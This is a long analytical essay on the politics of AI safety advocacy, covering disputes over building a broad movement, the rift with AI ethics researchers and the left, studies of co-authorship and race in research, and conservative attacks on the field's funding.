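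A second answer concerns the people with whom defenders of voluntary eugenics associate. In 2023 the psychologist Diana Fleischman argued on the EA Forum that most people endorse some form of eugenics. *Author of much discussed forum piece defending eugenics*, a later post there, reports that she hosted the podcast of the magazine Aporia. A British anti-fascist organisation has linked Aporia to far-right activists who promote ideas about race. Hosting the podcast does not make her responsible for the magazine's aims, and it has no bearing on whether her argument about embryos is sound. But the same few people often take part in discussions of both genetic enhancement and race, so an outsider who hears a rationalist praise genetic enhancement can reasonably ask what that person thinks about race.

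## The dispute among advocates over how broad a movement to build

AI safety advocates can lose allies even when nobody objects to their donors or history. A group that recruits its members' friends, writes in jargon outsiders don't know and prefers meeting officials to holding rallies will know few union organisers or pastors when it needs them. Many advocates accept that the field has these habits, but they disagree about whether a mass movement is the remedy and what would happen to the focus on existential risk within one.

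### How a shared background narrows a movement

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked them what big mistakes the field had made. Nine complained of too much abstract theory and eight of insularity. Six thought the field communicated badly with the wider world, and three said it had underrated public support and legislation. These figures are minimums because not every subject came up in every interview.

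The sample was also narrow. McLean chose interviewees partly because they were easy to reach, and many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* thought the interviewees' views were close to Open Philanthropy's. Complaints of insularity are more convincing when they come from insiders like these, but McLean did not try to measure the harm it had done.

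The eight described different kinds of insularity. Some said the field had dismissed AI ethics researchers or avoided academic journals, and others said it ignored the social sciences. Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work with people who thought as they did. A reader who replied in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* said this did not match their experience, and defended "x-risk" as a useful word for a necessary concept. The reader had heard that AI ethicists were uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them, but added that "maybe we are just bad at politics and coalition-building".

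Recruitment through acquaintances helps keep the movement small. In the 2024 EA Survey, 61% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact with effective altruists had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Recruiting this way may narrow the movement by education. About 30% of the respondents who named a university had attended one of the top 25 in the world rankings. Reliance on personal contact does not in itself keep women out, since women cited it more often than men.

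Men nevertheless dominate technical research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives the male share of the roughly 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed as 84% in one place and about nine in ten in another. Newer entrants are more mixed. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women's share of applicants to the fellowship rose from 24% in the seventh cohort to 31% in the tenth, in summer 2026. But their share of the applicants who met the mentors' standard went from 30% to 28%, though the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the lack of a rise.

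Figures on ethnicity are poorer. Three quarters of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were white, but many of them do not work on AI, and MATS considers its own data on race too thin to interpret. It is also unclear whether a more diverse membership would want different things. An earlier *EA Survey* analysis found that white, male and younger respondents were more likely to favour longtermist causes, but Ballan reports that in the 2024 survey demographic traits mattered little compared with how engaged people were. The field's demographics may therefore have more effect on whom its members know than on what they believe.

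The field also chose to persuade people privately, according to Transformer, partly for fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller on the subject helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. The strategy left advocates with little practice in making demands that outsiders could support. At the San Francisco march in March 2026, one sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", an allusion that few passers-by are likely to have understood.

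### The case for a broad movement

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI companies will always have more money than AI safety advocates, so advocates can match their power only by joining forces with larger constituencies. In his view, Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He also thinks people fight hardest over what is already hurting them, so he expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

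He calls these symptoms of a disease, which he identifies as a small group of unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power. He thinks existential-risk advocates have been fighting them all along. His account fits advocates who fear that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else. It fits less well with the fear that AI will escape human control, because an AI built by an accountable public agency could escape too.

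John Sherman worked in television and video for decades before an article by Yudkowsky in TIME alarmed him. He now runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". They should seek out parents worried about chatbots, neighbours fighting a data centre, "the whole thing, all of it". He also wants ordinary people to take the message to their own communities. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a fellowship for online creators who cover AI safety, adds that people in the field seldom try anything without firm proof that it will work. The field has never built this kind of movement, so nobody can have such proof.

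Public opinion supports part of this case. An NBC News poll cited by Transformer found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. A 2025 report by Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet the field has recruited fewer women than men. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) notes that opposition to data centres attracts both progressives and Trump voters, though it tends to stay local. Advocates are certainly too few to form a broad movement by themselves, since *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field employs the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff.

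### The case against building one

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement would do more harm than good. He says people join movements for a vague idea and a specific demand, and tend to see any change of demand as a betrayal. But AI safety advocates have to change their demands often, because the technology changes. By the time he wrote, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would have been campaigning for something unworkable.

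Other movements can change course because they can measure their success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no comparable figure for whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects members to drift towards causes with visible victories and larger followings, such as inequality or hostility to big companies, until they forget why the movement began.

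He also fears that building a broad movement could damage advantages the field already has. He argues that the moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 because senators believed the public opposition to it was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising populist conservatives, the moratorium's supporters could have called that opposition astroturf. Experts could also lose credibility, because most people would judge all AI safety work by the movement's worst moments. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is harder when the same donors fund both.

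Two events illustrate the danger. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that if the public understood the risk, it would reasonably want to shut AI down. Then, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

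Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. One attack cannot settle which lesson is right, but it does show that a violent fringe can attach itself to AI safety while the movement is still tiny, so staying small does not prevent this.

Leicht does recommend public campaigning by narrow groups that each speak credibly for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Similar groups could represent workers or artists. They would support AI safety on particular bills, and their mistakes would not count against it.

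### Power and distrust

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, focuses more on how the movement behaves than on its size. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he calls the field "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its members intend. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its worries, withholds some research and recruits students. Outsiders can't easily check the motives for these actions, and selfish people would do much the same. Ngo concludes that backlash is to be expected, citing attacks on billionaire philanthropy and suspicion from AI ethics researchers.

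He proposes that advocates seek legitimacy by informing the public openly, supporting mechanisms that stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already fear AI. He also thinks advocates should stop seeing it as their job to ensure a good outcome, because that belief tempts them to control other people.

Ngo offers examples and a plausible mechanism. He thinks AI safety seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, but he does not compare it with the environmental movement or the gun lobby, both of which raise money and court legislators. A later reviewer gave his post a score of zero, arguing that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent and that good conduct by advocates would not prevent this.

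His advice is also awkward for both of the other camps. Outsiders tend to distrust private expert advocacy like Leicht's. A coalition that took up the issue of data centres only as a way to raise superintelligence would look just as manipulative once its partners found out, though Sherman at least says openly that extinction is his main concern.

### No second cause

Others on LessWrong want AI safety to fight for its own policies and stay out of every other dispute. One writer imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth, and who posts about zoning reform between appearances before Congress. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The writer argues that AI safety figures who comment on housing, immigration or the Middle East damage the credibility of the whole field in the same way.

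Readers objected that some of these causes are not separate. One thought AI would most likely kill everyone by way of dictatorship, so AI safety includes resisting concentrated power, which the reader called a left-wing concern. The writer replied that Republicans held power and that much of the left did not believe AI would be transformative.

The argument is a stronger objection to Sherman than to McCoy. An AI safety group can back a bill alongside a teachers' union without adopting the union's position on school funding. The same writer also recommends finding champions in both parties and giving each side its own reason to care. Leicht's narrow groups would work in a similar way. The dispute is really about whether AI safety groups should adopt their allies' causes.

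### Whether allies crowd out existential risk

The Seismic report found that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. McCoy's side could argue that a cause the public ranks last needs allies to be heard at all, while Leicht could argue that a coalition will drop whatever its members care about least. Both inferences are sound, and which one matters more depends on what the partners do when they have to choose between priorities.

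Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that coalition partners will put their own interests first. A group worried about jobs has no reason to support rules for the most advanced models if it can get a bill about jobs instead. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls AI safety "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. It notes that Bernie Sanders talks at length about extinction, but his moratorium bill doesn't say how to reach an international treaty. Because the bill had almost no chance of passing, it is evidence of what the coalition promotes publicly, not of what it would give up in a negotiation.

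*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This doesn't answer Leicht, because it tests the reverse of his fear. He thinks that campaigns about immediate harms will displace existential risk in legislation, where attention and bargaining power are scarcer than worry.

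The defeat of the 2025 moratorium is the best evidence that broad alliances can help. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes one opponent, a Texas legislator and former teacher, who wanted guardrails above all to protect children. Her reason had little to do with extinction, yet her side's victory also protected state laws on catastrophic risk. Blocking a bill is easier than writing a law, however, because a coalition that writes a law must decide whose provisions to include.

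### Whether anyone can steer public concern

Sherman's approach works only if people who join over one issue go on to support another. He and McCoy give reasons to expect this, but no example of a campaign about jobs or data centres whose members went on to demand limits on superintelligence. Leicht's main counterexample is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. He notes that their support did not carry over to other causes. But a single referendum, on an issue the public had argued about for decades, is weak evidence about AI campaigns.

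Several of these writers draw different lessons from the climate movement. Transformer uses it to show that a warning about catastrophe can grow from a circle of scientists into a global cause without the violence one might expect. The LessWrong writer points out that polar bears and appeals to future children did not keep the issue from splitting along party lines, partly because fossil fuel companies spent heavily to divide people. A reader replied that the split was less complete, since about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, support climate action. One of McLean's interviewees, the METR researcher Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if worried environmentalists had founded the three biggest oil companies.

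The comparison with the climate movement suggests possibilities but isn't enough to choose between them. Climate campaigners had decades of temperature records and, eventually, visible damage, while AI safety advocates are warning about an event they hope will never happen.

Some doubt that a large coalition would help even if it kept to its original aims. One LessWrong commenter argued that the policies that would work are radical, such as a cap of eight AI chips per private owner and an international pause agreed with China. In the commenter's view, politicians will adopt these only if they understand what superintelligence could do, and talk of present harms distracts them from that. The commenter would reconsider if effective, feasible policies already existed and lacked only votes. Some evidence supports speaking plainly about superintelligence. By one advocate's count, 39 members of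 Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026.

### Whether time favours delay

Leicht's caution is easier to accept if public concern will grow on its own, as it has so far. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, the interviewer told him that the issue felt far more prominent than it had six months earlier. Officials can also change their minds without a movement. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on a federal bill that would trade safety rules for preemption, describes a marked shift in the Trump administration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Ngo also expects rising capabilities to bring in allies, though he warns that people much better at power struggles will come too.

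*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that policymakers' attention is brief and still focused on the wrong risks. It cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance first. Even MIRI, which had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, has changed course. Soares spoke at the San Francisco march, and in February he and Yudkowsky hosted Sanders at the institute's office.

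It makes more sense for advocates to delay making demands than to delay building relationships. They can wait to choose a threshold for dangerous models until they know more, and Leicht is probably right that an early choice would become outdated. But a union leader needs time to decide whether she trusts someone. If advocates first approach her after a disaster, she will have to decide whether to trust them while she is also judging their bill.

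## Why AI ethics researchers and parts of the left kept their distance

AI ethics researchers and left-wing critics of technology companies share some of AI safety advocates' worries, yet many have refused to work with them. They may object to the advocates' donors and ideology, disagree about which harms matter most, or see the advocates as rivals for attention and money. The remedy depends on the reason, since a group with different donors could win over critics who object only to the advocates' ties, but critics who disagree about harms would still refuse unless the group also made different demands.

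### The reply to the pause letter

FLI's March 2023 letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described the dangers of ever larger language models. The four did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published their reply, which gives all three reasons for keeping a distance.

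The reply calls longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and describes FLI as a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. It lists harms that the letter neglected: companies exploit workers and take people's data, synthetic media spread everywhere, and a few people gain too much power. It warns that fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distract from these harms, and criticises the letter's favourable press coverage.

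The disagreement about harms would probably have been enough for the four to refuse to support the letter, whoever had proposed the pause. They wanted laws that make companies document their training data, disclose synthetic media and answer for what their products do, and a six-month pause would have achieved none of this. But they overstated their case when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the current harms, since they also praised its call for watermarks, which help people recognise synthetic media.

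Mitchell separately said that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk was the supporter in the headlines. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* names his foundation as FLI's largest listed donor for 2021, with about $4.2 million. Buterin gave some 160 times as much that year, but people who judged FLI by its funding probably had Musk in mind.

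### The reasons critics have given

The complaint about distraction predates the letter. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo for the worry that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. Open Philanthropy was only then making AI a formal focus, so critics objected before most of the funding arrived.

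In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, argues that a large enough disaster should be taken seriously even if it is unlikely. A critic could accept this and still think the probability of an AI disaster is negligible.

The table sorts seven statements by the reasons they give. A dash means the reason does not appear in the published quotation or summary.

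| Date | Critic | Ties | Which harms matter | Attention and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Crawford and Calo | – | Systems already in use | Fears divert resources |
| March 2023 | "Stochastic Parrots" authors | Longtermism, FLI | Labour, data, synthetic media, power | Apocalypse talk distracts |
| March 2023 | Mitchell, in an interview | Letter benefits FLI's supporters | Active harms | – |
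| 2023 | *Nature* editorial | – | Risks today | Stop discussing doomsday |
| 2025 | Brookings Institution | – | Harms to marginalised communities | Abstract scenarios get priority |
| 2026 | Former Biden official | The left sees effective altruists as "the devil" | – | – |
| November 2026 | Silva and Oduro | Roots in eugenics | Racism against black people | Safety's money and influence shifted politics |

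Six of the seven statements mention which harms matter. Only the former official's remark, which Transformer repeats from Politico, cites only ties, and he was describing what other people in Washington think. This suggests the dispute over harms matters more than the ties. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of a few public statements, and someone who distrusts a group's donors may prefer to write about harms.

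Contempt on both sides also contributed to the distance. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers saw safety researchers dismiss their concerns as "pet issues", and that some had suffered professionally for raising those concerns at companies that now invest in safety. When an interviewer asked FLI's Max Tegmark in June 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". He has a point if extinction is likely and near, but it was a poor way to ask for help from people who had spent years working on surveillance. Safety researchers, in turn, complained that ethics researchers dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" and answered arguments with insults.

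### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far the divide extends beyond a few prominent people. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these.

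In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same field. Random pairing would have produced about half, by a rough calculation from the study's own figures. Safety researchers chose other safety researchers for 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers chose their own colleagues for 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher because it counts a collaboration between the fields once, while the separate figures each count it.)

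If every author belongs to one field or the other, these percentages fit together exactly. But 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers. The calculation therefore seems to have left them out or assigned them to one field, and either choice hides the people most likely to work across both. The 83.1% figure probably overstates how closed the two fields are.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When the researchers shuffled the two labels at random, however, the top 1% still lay on 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few people write with a great many others. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, against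 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is better evidence of a real but moderate separation.

None of this shows that anyone refused to collaborate, since people who train in different departments and attend different conferences seldom write together, even if they admire each other. Roytburg and Miller think the silos reflect two complaints. The first is the familiar one about distraction. The second comes from engineers, who find ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" hard to turn into changes to a model, so some of the distance was the safety side's choice.

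### Race in safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model identified 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named black communities.

Part of the gap follows from how the papers were coded. Each paper received exactly one label. The definition of ethics included discrimination, while safety covered the control and misuse of highly capable systems. A paper showing that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in African American English would normally be labeled ethics, so it could not appear among the safety papers that mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it is "partly true by construction" that race research counts as ethics.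 They chose the narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action.

The study offers three checks that it describes as independent of its labels. The first, how often safety papers mention race at all, does depend on them, because the labels decide which papers count as safety. The other two are more convincing. Across both fields, the study found 254 papers that focused on race, and only 3 of them described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which published just 2.5% of all the papers. These results show that research on race and research on safety rarely overlap, but not who is responsible, because authors choose their own words and often the conference as well.

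Only about 6% of AI ethics papers focused on race, and 1.8% named black communities, which is less than one might expect. Even so, if safety papers had focused on race at the same rate, about 130 of them would have done so.

By the same count, AI safety research looks less preoccupied with extinction than its reputation suggests. Interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Research on controlling AI systems, scheming by them, dangerous capabilities and biological risks accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The count may miss much of this work, because AI safety groups often publish outside conferences. But most of the safety research that ethics researchers see at conferences is about neither race nor catastrophe.

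### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The distraction argument rests on a factual claim, and Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of it in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how serious they would be.

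The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance after accounting for the many hypotheses tested. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

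One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small, statistically insignificant rise.

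Reading five headlines once is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage, and the participants do not set budgets or write laws. A reader can also worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

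Publication figures offer partial evidence that safety research grew very fast without shrinking ethics research as a whole. *Whose Safety?* reports that safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Ethics kept a roughly constant share of 5% to 7%, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

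AI safety also competes less directly with AI ethics for private money than critics suggest. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin fund AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. Without that fear, they might have given more to malaria nets or pandemic research, but there is little reason to think they would have paid for audits of biased software. Competition for officials' time is more plausible, because a government that builds an institute to test for biological weapons has fewer staff left to investigate hiring algorithms. Nobody seems to have measured the size of that loss.

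### Agreement without shared reasons

Some people tried to close the gap long before 2026. *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2021) summarized Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas's case for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a term from legal theory for when people agree on a rule but disagree about why it is right. For example, someone who fears biased policing and someone who fears losing control of AI could both want outsiders to inspect AI systems. Roytburg and Miller propose closer cooperation in research, including tests that check both whether a model resists manipulation and whether it treats groups fairly.

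Unions have since reached such agreements. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organised labour, published a joint statement urging Congress to protect workers and communities. The signatories included the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), the American Federation of Teachers and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as well as FLI and the youth group Encode. Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works, also signed. Its signature does not commit her to the statement, but it shows that an organisation can employ a critic of AI safety and still ally with FLI.

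The unions' concerns about AI are mostly their own. In April 2026 the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called AI "a right now issue", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She talked about lost jobs, discrimination and software that tracks workers' movements. At an event described in Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, she and the leaders of the car workers' and teachers' unions joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a pause in AI development until workers have a safety net. FLI had asked for a pause three years earlier because it feared that humans would lose control of AI.

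The teachers' union also shows that a financial tie does not always determine an organisation's position. It has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its president appeared with Sanders to demand that humans stay in charge. However, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members.

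Sanders went further than the unions and took up the fear of extinction. He had already warned in 2025 that people might lose control of AI, so his concern predated his meeting with Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026. That month he also spoke at a Stanford event about whether, in the words of its title, "The Oligarchs or The People" would control AI, as San José Spotlight's *Bernie Sanders warns about AI tsunami at Stanford town hall* (2026) reports. In April he held a public discussion at the Capitol with American and Chinese researchers about the danger to humanity. He told the audience that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats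 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose this.

MIRI, which hosted the February meeting, seems an awkward ally for Sanders. Peter Thiel's donations kept it going in its early years, and Sanders has spent his career attacking the political influence of billionaires. He may not have known about the donations, but if he did, they did not keep him away.

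### What changed

The ties were much the same in 2026 as in 2023. FLI still relied mainly on Buterin's gift, and Coefficient Giving was still the field's largest funder. But some advocates' demands had changed considerably. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the Pro-Human AI Declaration that FLI helped to organise contains 34 principles. It calls for labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, among other measures, and it opposes the concentration of power. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had asked for labels and accountability in 2023, and had complained that the pause letter ignored the concentration of power.

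AI ethics researchers had accused the Future of Life Institute (FLI) of sympathy with a posthuman future, but FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) criticises "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity in its preamble. Tegmark also shifted his emphasis. In 2023 he had said that other issues would cease to matter after extinction, but when he presented the declaration he talked about companies that want to replace every human job. Meredith Whittaker signed it, which suggests that such changes can win over at least one leading figure in AI ethics.

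Advocates had practical reasons to change their message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for Seismic, which is itself part of the AI safety field. A suspicious partner could conclude that FLI took up workers' problems because those messages tested well, but still accept its help with a labelling law.

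Public anger at AI companies grew over the same years and gave these groups a common opponent. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Sanders and Steve Bannon "fighting for the same thing". By October, left-wing groups were also using the language of safety. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that one group, Guardrails Action, threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

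The new demands and the public anger arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The new allies of 2026 were also mostly different people from the critics of 2023. The critics were researchers defending a view of what AI is and whom it hurts, while the allies were largely politicians and union leaders, who can sign a statement without endorsing a particular theory of AI. Much of the apparent reconciliation may therefore reflect new people joining, and the original critics may be as unconvinced as before.

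### The critics who still refuse

*Whose Safety?* is the fullest recent statement of the critics' case. In it, Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety research makes no attempt to address racism against black people, and they urge researchers and policymakers to resist this trend. They accept the TESCREAL thesis, but their main evidence is the field's publications, and new donors would not change that evidence.

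They also worry about how cooperation would affect their own subject, because readers may take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. A safety group that just added a few papers on bias to its programme would confirm this worry, because the group would still be deciding which harms count.

Critics who write about poorer countries raise a related objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk should not be dismissed entirely, but questions why wealthy parties in the global North get to call it the most important risk. It argues that the usual list of immediate harms also describes the global South's situation badly. A coalition of American unions and AI safety groups would not meet this objection.

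Some of these criticisms suggest a demand that AI safety advocates could adopt. Silva and Oduro note that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, although the frameworks of the chip maker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere cover it. Advocates who already press companies to honour such thresholds could also ask for one on racial discrimination. If critics then supported the demand, that would be good evidence that the dispute had been about harms. If they still refused to work with a group because of its funders, the group's ties would deserve more of the blame for the division.

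## How opponents publicise the ties and whether voters respond

AI ethics researchers made their case against AI safety groups in papers and statements that few voters read. Opponents of AI regulation have since publicised some of the same ties to a much larger audience. These opponents include advisers to President Trump, conservative policy groups and, since September 2026, the Pentagon.

Opponents usually attack in four steps. They trace a grant from an effective altruist donor to an AI safety group, infer that the donor controls the group, and apply one label to every group with such a grant. Officials and friendly media then repeat the label to audiences who may hear only the label. Most of the grants are real, but opponents rarely give the separate evidence needed to show control.

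### From funding maps to a label

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, has done much of the work of tracing these ties. *2023*, her Techdirt article on that year's panic about AI, used data published by the effective altruism movement's own organisations to estimate that the movement had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk since 2014. She later raised her estimate to more than $1 billion. In a post on X, copied in *Test Information Space*, she explained that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

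The $665 million is the paper value of Vitalik Buterin's gift and makes up more than half of the lower total. Counting only the roughly $390 million left after losses reduces the two totals to about $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion, so "over $1 billion" holds only for the larger one. Much of that money is also still unspent. Weiss-Blatt's figure is a reasonable high estimate of what donors have set aside, but it is weak evidence of how much they have spent on persuading the public.

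In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited her research in a post on X and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his evidence: 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, a gap he attributed to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including what the press may print about a technology the government promotes. Sacks would need to show, for example, that American opinion of AI worsened after the grants arrived, or that similar countries without such grants trust AI more.

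Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. Surveys by the Seismic Foundation support his point, since people ranked existential risk last. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people should fear most what the donors paid to warn them about. The money could still have made extinction a more familiar idea without causing the wider dislike of AI.

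Weiss-Blatt concluded from her map, which includes hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs, that the movement is "a top down one". Adelstein called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's conclusion has some support in the funding, since one funder supplied about 70% of the field's philanthropic income in 2025, but a map of grants cannot show whether anyone gave the recipients instructions. Open Philanthropy, as that funder was then called, told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders of both parties shared its view of the risks.

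Leicht uses party politics to explain why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates, who like technology more than most critics of AI companies do. Powerful Republicans worry about jobs and children's mental health, so attacking people with those worries would start a fight inside the party. Attacking AI safety advocates was safer, Leicht argues, because there were no effective altruists among Republican politicians and no "AI safety senators". He also blames old quarrels within Silicon Valley and some mistakes by the advocates themselves. If he is right, the label appeals to opponents partly because the advocates lack Republican friends, and better evidence of their independence from donors would not have prevented the attacks.

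### What the $5.9 billion counts

The largest figure in the dispute comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative policy group. The report adds $5.9 billion that a network of donors has already "deployed" to $37.8 billion that they have pledged. The network consists of effective altruist megadonors and the people behind Anthropic, including its founders, board members, investors and employees. According to the report's summary, they have also given over $611 million to political causes, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

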